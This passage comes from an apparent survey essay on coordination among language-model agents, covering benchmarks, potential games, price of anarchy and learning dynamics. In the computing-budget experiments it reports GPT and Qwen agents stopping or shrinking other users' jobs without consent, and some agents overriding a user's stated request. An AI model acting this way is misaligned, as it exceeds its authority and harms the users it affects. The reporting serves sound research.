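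Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents the same short set of written principles for avoiding strategies that depend on arbitrary conventions or role assignments. Models given these principles consistently removed the wall. Across nine games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But they could also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game, agents kept paying to reveal the answer, which guaranteed 5 a round, although they had time to establish a convention and go on to earn 10 a round.

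Companies could agree on such principles without agreeing on a goal or sharing their models. The principles resemble the conventions discussed earlier, except that agents use them to decide how to act when no convention exists. The principles helped less when the agents wrote programs, which often failed to allow for unusual cases.

### Longer tasks with several kinds of teamwork

These games last a few moves, while real projects require agents to follow a shared plan for hours. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Alem, a survival game in which three agents explore, mine, make tools and fight monsters. Some achievements need only one agent, but others need two or three to act on the same target at the same moment, or need one agent to start a task and another to finish it within a short time.

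Thirteen models earned about 6% of the maximum reward on average. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 15% on the hardest setting. Three of the researchers played one session on that setting and earned 22% in 455 of the 10,000 available steps, so the models' low scores can't be entirely due to the game being impossible.

Models that did well individually did not always coordinate well. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary achievements but only 4.2% for those that needed coordination. The much smaller Gemma 4 26B earned 5.9% and 9.5% respectively. GPT-5.4's agents gave each other resources more often than any other team did, so they were not simply ignoring one another, but they rarely turned this help into joint achievements.

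Messages mattered most. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score for ordinary achievements fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. When its agents could send messages, they often proposed a shared target, said who should act and agreed on the timing. Reducing the model's reasoning time lowered both scores. The agents also needed to know how joint tasks worked. Gemma 4 31B scored 8.8% on coordination when its prompt explained the rules for joint tasks and pointed out opportunities as they arose, but 0.7% when the prompt gave only the rules of the underlying game.

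Mixing models made coordination worse. All six mixed teams had lower coordination scores than the same three models averaged in single-model teams, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points. Five of the six did better on ordinary achievements. Six teams is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the failures between strangers in the light game.

The prompt describes the game as cooperative and instructs each agent to maximise "the number of achievements", without specifying whether these are the agent's own or the team's. The score counts each achievement once for the whole team, so an agent that repeats a teammate's achievement may be following its instructions without raising the score. This ambiguity could explain some of the shortfall, but not all of it, because GPT-5.4 and the Gemma models received the same instructions. The experiment did not include any Claude models, and results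 from one game may not apply to others.

### Whether more capable models cooperate better

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's score on a general leaderboard and its team's output. But with only eight models, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The experiment is better evidence that a capable model can fail at a task it is able to do, since o3 nearly reached the maximum when the system answered its requests.

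Other studies also found exceptions in both directions. In the light game, Qwen3-14B reliably removed the wall, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, from the same family but with roughly 70 times as many parameters, switched on the light whatever it saw. Longer reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini more likely to imagine a shared convention. It made the newer Grok 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 less likely to do so, and they removed the wall more often. But GPT-5.6 Sol, also from 2026, removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

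Capability still matters. The weakest model in Alem, Llama 3.1 8B, earned almost nothing for coordination, and the strongest model overall also scored highest on coordination. A plausible reading is that a team needs a certain level of skill to carry out a joint plan, but that more skill does not make its members share information or recognise what their partners don't know.

Newer training can reduce some of these problems. When Shen and colleagues repeated their tests with Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news recommender, both teams and single agents recommended less misinformation than before, but the gap between them stayed at 0.14. A developer who tested only the single agent would have seen the improvement but not that the team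 still scored lower.

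## When do agents with different goals jointly maximise some function?

Agents with separate goals can behave as if they were jointly maximising a function that nobody gave them, whereas the language-model teams in those experiments often failed to maximise an objective they shared. In the first cluster game, A and B each wanted only their own jobs done, yet their choices increased the number of hoarders. If we know such a function, we can predict where the agents will settle by solving one optimisation problem instead of a game.

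In any game, the Nash equilibria maximise some function. One such function is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching alone, with a minus sign in front, which is zero at every Nash equilibrium and negative everywhere else. But this function doesn't describe how the agents behave, because it can fall when one agent's profitable move leaves another with more to gain than before. A function that describes their behaviour has to rise whenever one of them makes itself better off.

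### A test with four moves

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the standard definition in 1996. A function φ is an exact potential if, whenever agent i switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ and the others stay put,

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

They also gave a test for whether a game has an exact potential. In the test, two agents take turns to switch action and then take turns to switch back, so the game returns to its starting point after four moves. If a potential φ exists, the changes in the mover's own payoff over the four moves must add up to zero, because φ has returned to its starting value. Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that a finite game has an exact potential if the sum is zero for every such cycle. The first cluster game has only one cycle to check.

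| Move | Mover's payoff | Change | φ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A starts hoarding** | 3 to 4 | +1 | 1 |
| **B starts hoarding** | 0 to 1 | +1 | 2 |
| **A goes back to sharing** | 1 to 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **B goes back to sharing** | 4 to 3 | −1 | 0 |

The changes cancel, and adding them up along the way gives a potential equal to the number of hoarders. This potential is highest where the total number of jobs is lowest.

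Matching Pennies fails the test. Suppose A earns 1 if it picks the same machine as B and loses 1 otherwise, while B earns 1 if the machines differ and loses 1 if they match. Whoever is losing gains 2 by switching, which makes the other agent the loser. After four switches the agents are back at their original choices, and the switchers' gains add up to 8. No function of their choices can rise with every switch and still return to its original value.

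A game can fail the test merely because no function matches the size of every payoff change, even though one matches the direction. Suppose B's jobs are shorter, so that it finishes 3 instead of 1 when both agents hoard. The second change in the table becomes +3 and the sum becomes 2, so the game no longer has an exact potential. But hoarding is still better for both agents whatever the other does, so every profitable move still raises the number of hoarders.

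If the function only has to rise whenever an agent makes a profitable move, one exists in a finite game exactly when no series of profitable moves, each by one agent, leads back to its start. When there is no such series, we can build the function by scoring each outcome by the number of other outcomes from which profitable moves can lead to it. A profitable move from X to Y always raises the score, because X and every outcome that leads to X also lead to Y.

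An exact potential game has the same equilibria as a game in which every agent receives φ. Like a team with a shared objective, the agents can therefore get stuck at an equilibrium that does not maximise φ. When agents receive the difference reward, φ is the designer's objective, but when their goals come from elsewhere, φ may be something nobody cares about.

### What two competing firms maximise

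Economists have asked the same question about markets. A monopolist maximises its profit, and a competitive market behaves, under standard assumptions, as if it maximised social welfare. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, looked for a "fictitious" objective for the cases in between, where a few firms compete.

Suppose two firms sell q₁ and q₂ units, and the price minus the cost of a unit is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), and firm 2's has the same form. The potential is

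φ = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

The terms of φ that contain q₁ are 12q₁ − q₁² − q₁q₂, which is firm 1's profit. The remaining terms depend only on firm 2's output, so a change in q₁ changes φ and firm 1's profit by the same amount. The same is true of q₂ and firm 2's profit. In the table, total surplus means the firms' profits plus what buyers gain by paying less than the goods are worth to them.

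| Output of each firm | Joint profit | Potential | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 36 | 45 | 54 |
| **4** | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| **6** | 0 | 36 | 72 |

The two firms settle at 4 units each, where the potential is highest. That is more than the 3 each that would maximise their joint profit, and less than the 6 each that would maximise total surplus.

In each row, the potential is halfway between the other two numbers. With n firms of equal size in this example, the potential equals 1/n of the joint profit plus (n − 1)/n of the total surplus. It therefore equals profit when there is one firm and approaches total surplus as the number of firms grows, which matches the two extremes in Slade's question.

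Slade also showed that equilibria that do not maximise the fictitious objective are unstable in all but exceptional cases. Suppose, for example, that each unit a rival sells lowers a firm's price by 3 instead of 1. The firms are in equilibrium at 2.4 units each, where the new potential is 28.8. If firm 1 raises its output slightly to 2.5, firm 2's best reply is 2.25, and firm 1's best reply to that is 2.625. The gap keeps widening until firm 1 sells 6 units and firm 2 sells none, where the potential is 36. We can therefore use the potential to judge which equilibrium is likely to last.

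The method covers only some markets. Yildiz (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Potential Games* that competition in quantities has an exact potential if and only if demand is linear, meaning that every extra unit lowers the price by the same amount. With curved demand, a rival's extra unit affects a large firm's incentives differently from a small firm's, so the payoff changes around a cycle no longer cancel. When firms compete in prices with differentiated products, demand must be symmetric as well as linear.

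If both firms have the same constant unit cost, a looser function still exists, which is the product of the two outputs and the profit margin. Firm 1's profit is q₁ times the margin, so for any fixed positive q₂, this function rises exactly when firm 1's profit does. It also describes the two firms in the linear example, where it too is highest at 4 units each. Both functions fit the direction of the firms' moves, so that direction is no reason to call either one their real objective.

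### Splitting a game into three parts

Most games have no exact potential, but they can be close to having one. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) proved in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that every finite game splits uniquely into a part with a potential, a cyclic part like Matching Pennies, and a part that doesn't affect strategy.

The irrelevant part of an agent's payoff is the part that depends only on the other agents' actions. In the first cluster game, A gets 3 or 4 if B shares, an average of 3.5, and 0 or 1 if B hoards, an average of 0.5. These averages are the irrelevant part of A's payoff, since A cannot affect them. Subtracting them leaves A with −0.5 for sharing and 0.5 for hoarding, whatever B does. B's hoarding reduces A's payoff by 3 jobs, but this loss is entirely in the irrelevant part, so it doesn't influence either agent's choice.

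We can therefore change that part freely without changing what the agents do. If we swap the averages, so that A gets 0.5 when B shares and 3.5 when B hoards, and do the same for B, the game becomes:

| | B shares | B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **A hoards** | 1, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each agent still gains 1 by hoarding, and the potential is still the number of hoarders, but mutual hoarding is now the best outcome for both. Candogan and colleagues show that changing this part alone can make a game's equilibria coincide with its Pareto-efficient outcomes. An observer who saw only the agents' actions could not tell the good version of the cluster game from the bad one, so a function inferred from behaviour cannot replace a measure of how good the outcomes are.

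The other two parts are easy to separate when there are two agents with two actions each. In the version where B's jobs are shorter, the changes around the cycle were +1, +3, −1 and −1, which sum to 2. Dividing that sum evenly over the four moves gives a cyclic part of 0.5 per move. Subtracting the cyclic part leaves +0.5, +2.5, −1.5 and −1.5, which sum to zero and so come from a potential. That potential is 0 when both agents share and is still highest, at 3, when both hoard.

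Ordinary rock–paper–scissors is entirely cyclic. If the players double the stake whenever paper meets scissors, the formulas of Candogan and colleagues give the game both a potential part, which favours scissors over rock and rock over paper, and a larger cyclic part.

The distance from a game to the nearest potential game also limits the error in using the potential game's equilibria to predict what agents will do in the original. If no payoff differs by more than 0.1 between the two games, then at any equilibrium of the potential game, no agent could gain more than 0.2 in the original game by changing only its own strategy.

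Larger games leave more room for cycles. With two agents and two actions each, the potential part takes three numbers to describe and the cyclic part takes one. With ten agents, the potential part takes 1,023 numbers and the cyclic part takes 4,097.

### Predicting whether learning will settle

A designer who could measure how close a game is to having a potential might be able to tell in advance whether learning agents will settle down. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, tested this idea with a score they call potentialness,

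‖potential part‖ / (‖potential part‖ + ‖cyclic part‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the game with B's shorter jobs, the two sizes are √11 (about 3.3) and 1, so the score is about 0.77. A potential game scores 1 and a purely cyclic game 0.

In a million games of each size with randomly drawn payoffs, the average score fell as the number of agents or actions grew. The next test used a common learning method in which each agent gradually shifts probability towards actions that have given it high payoffs. The method rarely reached an equilibrium in games that scored below 0.4 and mostly did in games that scored above 0.6. This is partly because high-scoring games are more likely to have a strict equilibrium, where any agent that switched actions alone would do worse, and methods of this type can only settle at strict equilibria. But even among games that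 had a strict equilibrium, a higher score made the method more likely to reach an equilibrium.

The score also differed between kinds of auction. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, even if it loses. Two bidders who both value the item at 1 keep slightly outbidding each other until their bids are close to 1. Then one does better by bidding nothing, the other cuts its bid, and the bids start rising again. This auction had a low score and the learners never settled, whereas they converged in first-price and second-price auctions, which scored much higher. When bidders in an all-pay auction don't know each other's values, there is an equilibrium in which they don't randomise their bids, and gradient-based methods can learn it. Convergence therefore depends on what the bidders know as well as on the auction's rules.

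A high score doesn't mean the agents will reach a good outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores exactly 1, and the agents reliably learn to defect. The score also takes a lot of computation for more than a few agents. If each agent has five actions, the main matrix has on the order of 10,000 entries for two agents and 10 million for four. Random payoffs lack the structure of real tasks, so a designer shouldn't treat 0.4 and 0.6 as general thresholds.

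### Gradient steps that go in circles

The simplest example of failed learning has one player who chooses a number x to make xy small and another who chooses y to make xy large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If each player repeatedly takes a small step of size η in the direction that helps it most, then

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx,

and squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

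Although both players follow their own gradients correctly, they circle the equilibrium and move slightly further from it with every step. With η = 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 64% in a hundred steps. Smaller steps slow the drift, but even in the limit of infinitely small steps, the players would stay on the same circle and never reach the equilibrium.

In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018), David Balduzzi and colleagues used games like this to explain why gradient methods fail when there are several losses to minimise. They split the players' combined motion into a part that follows a potential and a part that rotates, much as Candogan and colleagues split finite games. They also proposed a gradient correction that counteracts the rotation. In the xy game, this correction pulls the players towards zero, so they spiral inwards.

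In general, the correction for one player depends on the other players' payoffs. An owner who trains all the agents has access to those payoffs, but rival companies do not. Some methods need less information. For example, players in the xy game who extrapolate from their last two gradients also spiral inwards if their steps are small enough.

The average position over one full circle is the equilibrium, which helps someone who only wants to compute it. But if x and y are the prices of two competing sellers, customers always pay the prices on the circle, not the average.

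### What no learning rule can guarantee

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule in a large class, which they called uncoupled, is guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium in every game. Under an uncoupled rule, each agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs.

The proof covers deterministic rules in continuous time that react only to current play. In 2006 Hart and Mas-Colell described a rule outside its scope, which uses randomness and a memory of two rounds. An agent repeats its action if nobody changed anything between those rounds and it is already making its best reply. Otherwise it picks at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, the agents will eventually reach one and stay there. But they find it by random search, which can take extremely long when a large team has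 millions of joint actions.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when the number of agents is large enough relative to the number of actions, some simple rule finds a definite equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games without ties that have one. The paper also notes that no simple rule does so in every such game, whatever the number of agents and actions. Real systems are not random draws from these games, so the result doesn't guarantee that any particular system will settle.

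In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) showed that in some games no continuous rule of motion converges to the Nash equilibria, even if the agents know everything about each other's payoffs.

The result is narrower than it first appears. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), which shares two authors with the paper that proved the result, points out two restrictions. First, the proof uses a single game with three actions per player, and that game is degenerate, meaning it depends on numerical coincidences that almost no game has. Second, the proof uses the strictest of several definitions of convergence. Under this definition, every equilibrium must be a resting point, and some function must fall steadily everywhere else and take the same value at all equilibria that are connected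 to one another.

Under a looser definition, every game has a convergent rule, which is to pick one equilibrium and move directly towards it. This is hardly learning, because somebody has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues prove that a computer could compute each step of such a rule efficiently only if it could also compute equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt. They also describe a more elaborate family of rules for non-degenerate games, which has a similar problem. They conjecture that every rule guaranteed to converge is this hard to compute, but show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to establish this.

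*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), a preprint by Milionis and colleagues, reports a stronger result for approximate equilibria. In some games, the long-run behaviour of any dynamics differs from the set of approximate equilibria. These games form a set of positive measure, so the result does not depend on coincidences. It also uses a demanding idea of convergence, and agents could still end up at one particular equilibrium.

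Many simple learning rules do reach something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. If a traffic light tells each of two drivers whether to go, and neither would gain by disobeying while the other obeys, the resulting pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium. When agents learn until none could have done better by replacing one action with another every time it played it, the overall frequency of their joint actions approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Bichler and colleagues warn about agents that pass only a weaker test, that none could have done better by playing one fixed action throughout. Such agents can settle into a pattern where everyone always plays an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do.

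The mathematics behind the impossibility theorem also bears on whether a learning system maximises anything. Biggar and colleagues recount a theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978. It implies that for any continuous dynamics in a bounded, closed space, some function rises steadily except in regions to which the system can keep returning, given arbitrarily small nudges. Within each of those regions, the function is constant. Any group of agents whose learning fits that description therefore climbs some function in this sense, but the function depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. For players who circle forever in the xy game, it is constant everywhere, so it cannot be used to predict their behaviour.

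### Games with many steps

In a Markov game, the agents act repeatedly in changing states, as in a Markov decision process, but each has its own reward. An agent may also have several aims. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic signals at two neighbouring junctions. Each controller has to balance throughput against fairness between its queues, and cars that leave one junction join the queues at the other.

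Lin and colleagues study outcomes in which neither controller could improve on one of its aims without doing worse on another, given what its neighbour does. They prove that these are exactly the Nash equilibria that result when each controller maximises a weighted sum of its aims, for some positive weights. Weighted sums missed the compromise of 2 jobs each for the research and sales departments earlier, but here agents may randomise. A coin toss between the two extreme schedules gives each department 2.5 jobs on average, so the compromise is no longer efficient. Each controller's aims can therefore be combined into one number, but this does not show that a single function describes both controllers jointly.

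Agents with different goals can jointly maximise one function of all their policies, called the potential, when they are in a Markov potential game. In such a game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected long-run reward. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that these games always have an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. It also proves that if each agent follows the gradient of its own reward, the agents approach an equilibrium in a time that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. As in any potential game, this may not be the equilibrium with the highest potential.

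Two kinds of Markov game certainly have a potential. In the first, all the agents receive the same reward, and the potential is the expected long-run total of that reward. In the second, the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next, and the game in each state has its own potential. The potential for the whole game is then the sum of these, weighted by how often each state occurs.

When actions do affect the next state, a potential in each state doesn't guarantee a potential for the whole game, as Leonardos and colleagues also point out. Suppose A and B each choose one of two machines tonight, and neither earns anything until tomorrow. If they choose the same machine, A receives a bonus of 1 tomorrow, and if they choose different ones, B does. In each state, the rewards don't depend on the actions taken there, so the game in that state has a constant potential. Over the two nights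 together, however, A wants to match B and B wants to avoid A, which is Matching Pennies again. A company that checked each night separately would find a potential both times, but its agents would still keep switching machines in response to each other.

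## How much is lost when each agent serves a different person?

If a potential function exists, it helps predict where agents with different goals will settle, but not how much better they could have done. The price of anarchy measures that gap, and it was 3 in the first cluster game. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999, and road traffic soon became its best-known application.

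### Two roads and a free link

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. Commuters can reach a station by two roads. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. Everyone therefore takes the narrow road, and every trip lasts an hour. If only a fraction x took it, the average trip would last

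x · x + (1 − x) · 1

hours. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4. Since travel time is a cost, the price of anarchy is the equilibrium time divided by the best time, which is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible in a network of any size or shape, if each road's delay is a linear function of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic. A later proof is shorter. Suppose road e takes aₑx + bₑ hours when it carries traffic x, where aₑ and bₑ are not negative. Let fₑ be its traffic at equilibrium and gₑ its traffic under some other plan, and let C(f) and C(g) be the total travel times.

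1. At equilibrium, every driver is on a quickest route. If we froze the delays at their equilibrium levels, no other plan would take less time in total, so C(f) ≤ Σ gₑ(aₑfₑ + bₑ).
2. Each term of that sum equals gₑ(aₑgₑ + bₑ) + aₑgₑ(fₑ − gₑ). The first part is the time drivers really spend on the road under the other plan. The second part is largest when gₑ is half of fₑ, so it is at most aₑfₑ²/4, which is no more than a quarter of the equilibrium time on that road.
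3. Adding up the roads gives C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, and therefore C(f) ≤ (4/3) C(g).

The loss can be much larger when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it, but the best plan averages only about 0.28 hours, so the ratio is about 3.5. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) reports that when delays are polynomials of degree d, the worst ratio grows in proportion to d/log d. The ratio can therefore grow without limit as delays get steeper, but Roughgarden and Tardos prove that the equilibrium never takes more total time than the best plan for twice as much traffic.

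The loss also depends on how much of the traffic each driver controls. If a few large users each control a noticeable share, as a few agents on one cluster would, the bound for linear delays can rise from 4/3 to 5/2. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) gives the 5/2 figure for drivers whose individual choices affect delays. These bounds are worst cases. For traffic in Singapore, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an upper estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22.

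In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose two routes lead to the station, each with a wide road that takes an hour and a narrow road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 hours. The city then builds a link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes no time to cross, so drivers can now use both narrow roads. This is never slower than either old route, so everyone does it, and every trip takes 2 hours. A driver gains nothing by returning to an old route, which also takes 2 hours, one on the narrow road and one on the wide road.

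Every driver loses half an hour, so we can call the new outcome worse without choosing an overall measure. The price of anarchy does require a measure. Here we use total travel time, which gives 2/1.5 = 4/3. If we used the longest trip instead, the ratio could be unbounded for some networks, even with linear delays, according to *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021).

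### The same requests, with one agent or several

These traffic models assume that every driver finds the quickest route. Language-model agents may lose more than selfish drivers because they make mistakes, or less because they help one another. Paliskara and colleagues measured the loss in 77 scenarios with five language models from 2026. In each scenario, they compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for all the users, with a team in which each agent served one user and could message the others.

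The table gives the results of two Anthropic models in three of the four environments, as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| **Merge queue** | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| **Clinic, facts in one call** | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| **Clinic, facts scattered** | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

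The computing-budget environment includes the scenario mentioned earlier, in which four users' jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for Monday's launch review and Viktor needs 54 million for a paper. Omar has routine checks that need 72 million, and Rosa has a 90-million-token build that she says can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically. At their planned speeds they use about 320,000 tokens a minute, which would exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Each user's jobs need fifteen hours, so almost nothing finishes unless an agent intervenes. Postponing Rosa's build and dropping Omar's checks would still leave Nadia's and Viktor's jobs 26 million tokens over budget.

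Agents that could not message one another reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Messages helped, but as teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, as judged by another language model. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group's score rewarded conduct that the affected users had reason to resent.

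In the merge queue, four users each want a software fix released before a deadline, but there are too few test machines to check all four fixes in time. Teams should release the most valuable fixes first. Among pairs of fixes that a team released, the more valuable one came first 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Coordinators got the order right 97% to 100% of the time.

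The clinic has a full calendar and between 17 and 52 callers, each with an agent. An agent with an urgent patient must move someone's routine appointment. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient is seen in time and the clinic finds another slot for the displaced patient.

The fourth environment, group food orders and bookings, measures whether the group honours one user's request. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks the group not to spend its shared budget on a certified gluten-free main course, because two side dishes are enough for him. Another agent can defeat this request by generously ordering him the main course anyway. Across all such scenarios, coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

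The teams' shortfall is not strictly a price of anarchy, because nobody checked whether the agents had reached an equilibrium. It also has causes unrelated to having separate agents. Opus 5 teams fell 70 points short of the best plan for the computing budget, but the coordinator fell 36 points short on its own. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 88 and 68. The choice of job values had little influence on the comparison. When the researchers changed the values but kept their order, the winner stayed the same in almost every scenario.

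### Knowing all the requests and being responsible for them

The coordinator sees every user's request and has to serve everyone, while a team agent starts with one user and that user's request. The gap between them could therefore come from the team agent's missing information, its narrower responsibility or both.

The clinic partly separates the two. In half its scenarios, a patient gives all the urgent facts in one call, and in the other half the facts arrive over several calls, some from relatives. If missing information caused the gap, the gap should nearly disappear when one call contains everything. It shrank from 15 points to 4 for Sonnet 5 and from 36 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 14 to 12 for Opus 5. Even when the facts were scattered, at least one agent had learned everything relevant by the end of the run for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed. The agents often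 booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

More communication didn't always help either. Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded with 81% of patients when they couldn't message one another and with 70% when they could. In both conditions the agents could read the same calendar and patient notes, so even those that couldn't message had a way to share facts.

In the group orders, by contrast, message timing seems to have mattered a great deal. The agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in at least 94% of runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time when the platform blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, and 46% of the time when it didn't. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

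The design of the clinic scenarios may exaggerate the gap. Paliskara and colleagues screened them to ensure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed with 80% of patients, but set no similar requirement for teams.

### Remedies that beat the coordinator

For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directs the others. Every version with a lead did better than a team without one. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator, even if the lead could only give advice, but teams of sixteen did not.

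The lead had better instructions than the coordinator, though. Its instructions were to put the budget where it would do "the most good per token" and to avoid splitting it equally out of habit, while the coordinator's request ended "Do your best for everyone". A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have outperformed the lead. The lead also does much of what a coordinator does, since it pursues an objective for the whole group and the users tell their own agents to accept its decisions.

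Adding a lead without guidance can make results worse. In the hardest merge-queue scenario, it lowered the result from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. Telling the agents the release manager's order of priority worked better. With that information and no lead, Opus 5 agents reached 97%. Sonnet 5 agents reached 67%, or 95% when their instructions also ruled out, from the start, the last fix in the order. That extra instruction lowered Opus 5's result to 83%. These versions had only about five runs per scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain.

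In the clinic, three instructions were enough to raise the teams' success rates above the coordinators'. The agents were told to look for a routine appointment they could move before offering an urgent patient anything else, to act on news about a patient even if another caller supplied it, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5, compared with 84% and 74% for their coordinators. The coordinators received none of these instructions, so again the result shows how much a team can improve but doesn't show that a team is the better arrangement.

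### Conflict, or nobody setting priorities?

None of these remedies changed whom each agent served, yet most of them recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the users' goals were not the main obstacle. In the computing-budget scenario, Omar had told his agent to drop as many jobs as necessary, and Rosa had offered to wait. Their agents could have freed more than half of the demand without going against anybody's wishes. In the merge queue, every agent, like the coordinator, already had instructions in its notes to help release the most valuable set of fixes. The agents lacked a decision about which fix came first and which would have to wait.

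Some conflict remained because Nadia wanted as many of her jobs finished as possible, Viktor wanted all of his finished, and the budget could not cover both. Paliskara and colleagues also chose requests that compete only mildly and leave room for compromise, so we can learn little from their results about users with opposed interests. A remedy can also work without supplying what was missing, as when a toll eases congestion caused by an accident.

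A cleaner test would keep the separate agents but show each one all the requests and tell it to serve everyone. Any remaining gap would then come from acting separately. The experiments in which teams shared one goal suggest a gap would remain, since several of those teams withheld information or failed to agree on who should do what.

### Games in which selfishness pays

The conflict is much sharper in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where six models were told to maximise their own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. A group scores 0% if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates, and the average was 7%. The newer models defected almost every time, with or without extended reasoning, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Here the incentives are the obvious cause, because defecting follows from the instruction.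 The GovSim agents described earlier often exhausted a shared fishery, but they at least had later rounds in which restraint could benefit them.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules while still instructing the models to act selfishly. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The percentages below are averages over all four games.

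- **Repetition (59%).** After each round there is an 80% chance of another. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Continued cooperation is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average, while defecting now brings 3 points and then 4 more on average.
- **Reputation (32%).** Each round brings a new partner, who can see what the agent did before. The score fell to 23% when partners could also see the records of the agent's past partners.
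- **Mediation (70%).** An agent may hand its choice to a mediator that has announced its plan. One such plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. If the other agent delegates, delegating too earns 2, while defecting independently earns 1.
- **Contracts (80%).** The agents can agree that a lone defector pays its partner 2. Cooperating then earns 2 whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1.

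The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In theory, all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation, though reputation can do so only if the records are detailed enough, so the wide range of scores reflects how well the models used them. But universal defection is also an equilibrium under all four. In a simulated population where models that earned more became more common, average scores rose to nearly 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 2% with none of the arrangements.

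A mediator is like a coordinator that each user is free to refuse, so it is easier to introduce among people who don't share a principal. It still requires someone all sides trust to carry out the announced plan. Contracts need a way to enforce payments, which rival companies' agents may not have. These games also involve only two or three players and a few actions, whereas the agents sharing a computing budget had to work out which plan was good.

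### Prices that suit the sellers

More cooperation among agents is not always better for everyone else. One of CoopEval's four games is a version of the traveller's dilemma in which the cooperative choice is to name the highest price. If customers had to pay those prices, the arrangements that helped the agents cooperate would have helped them overcharge.

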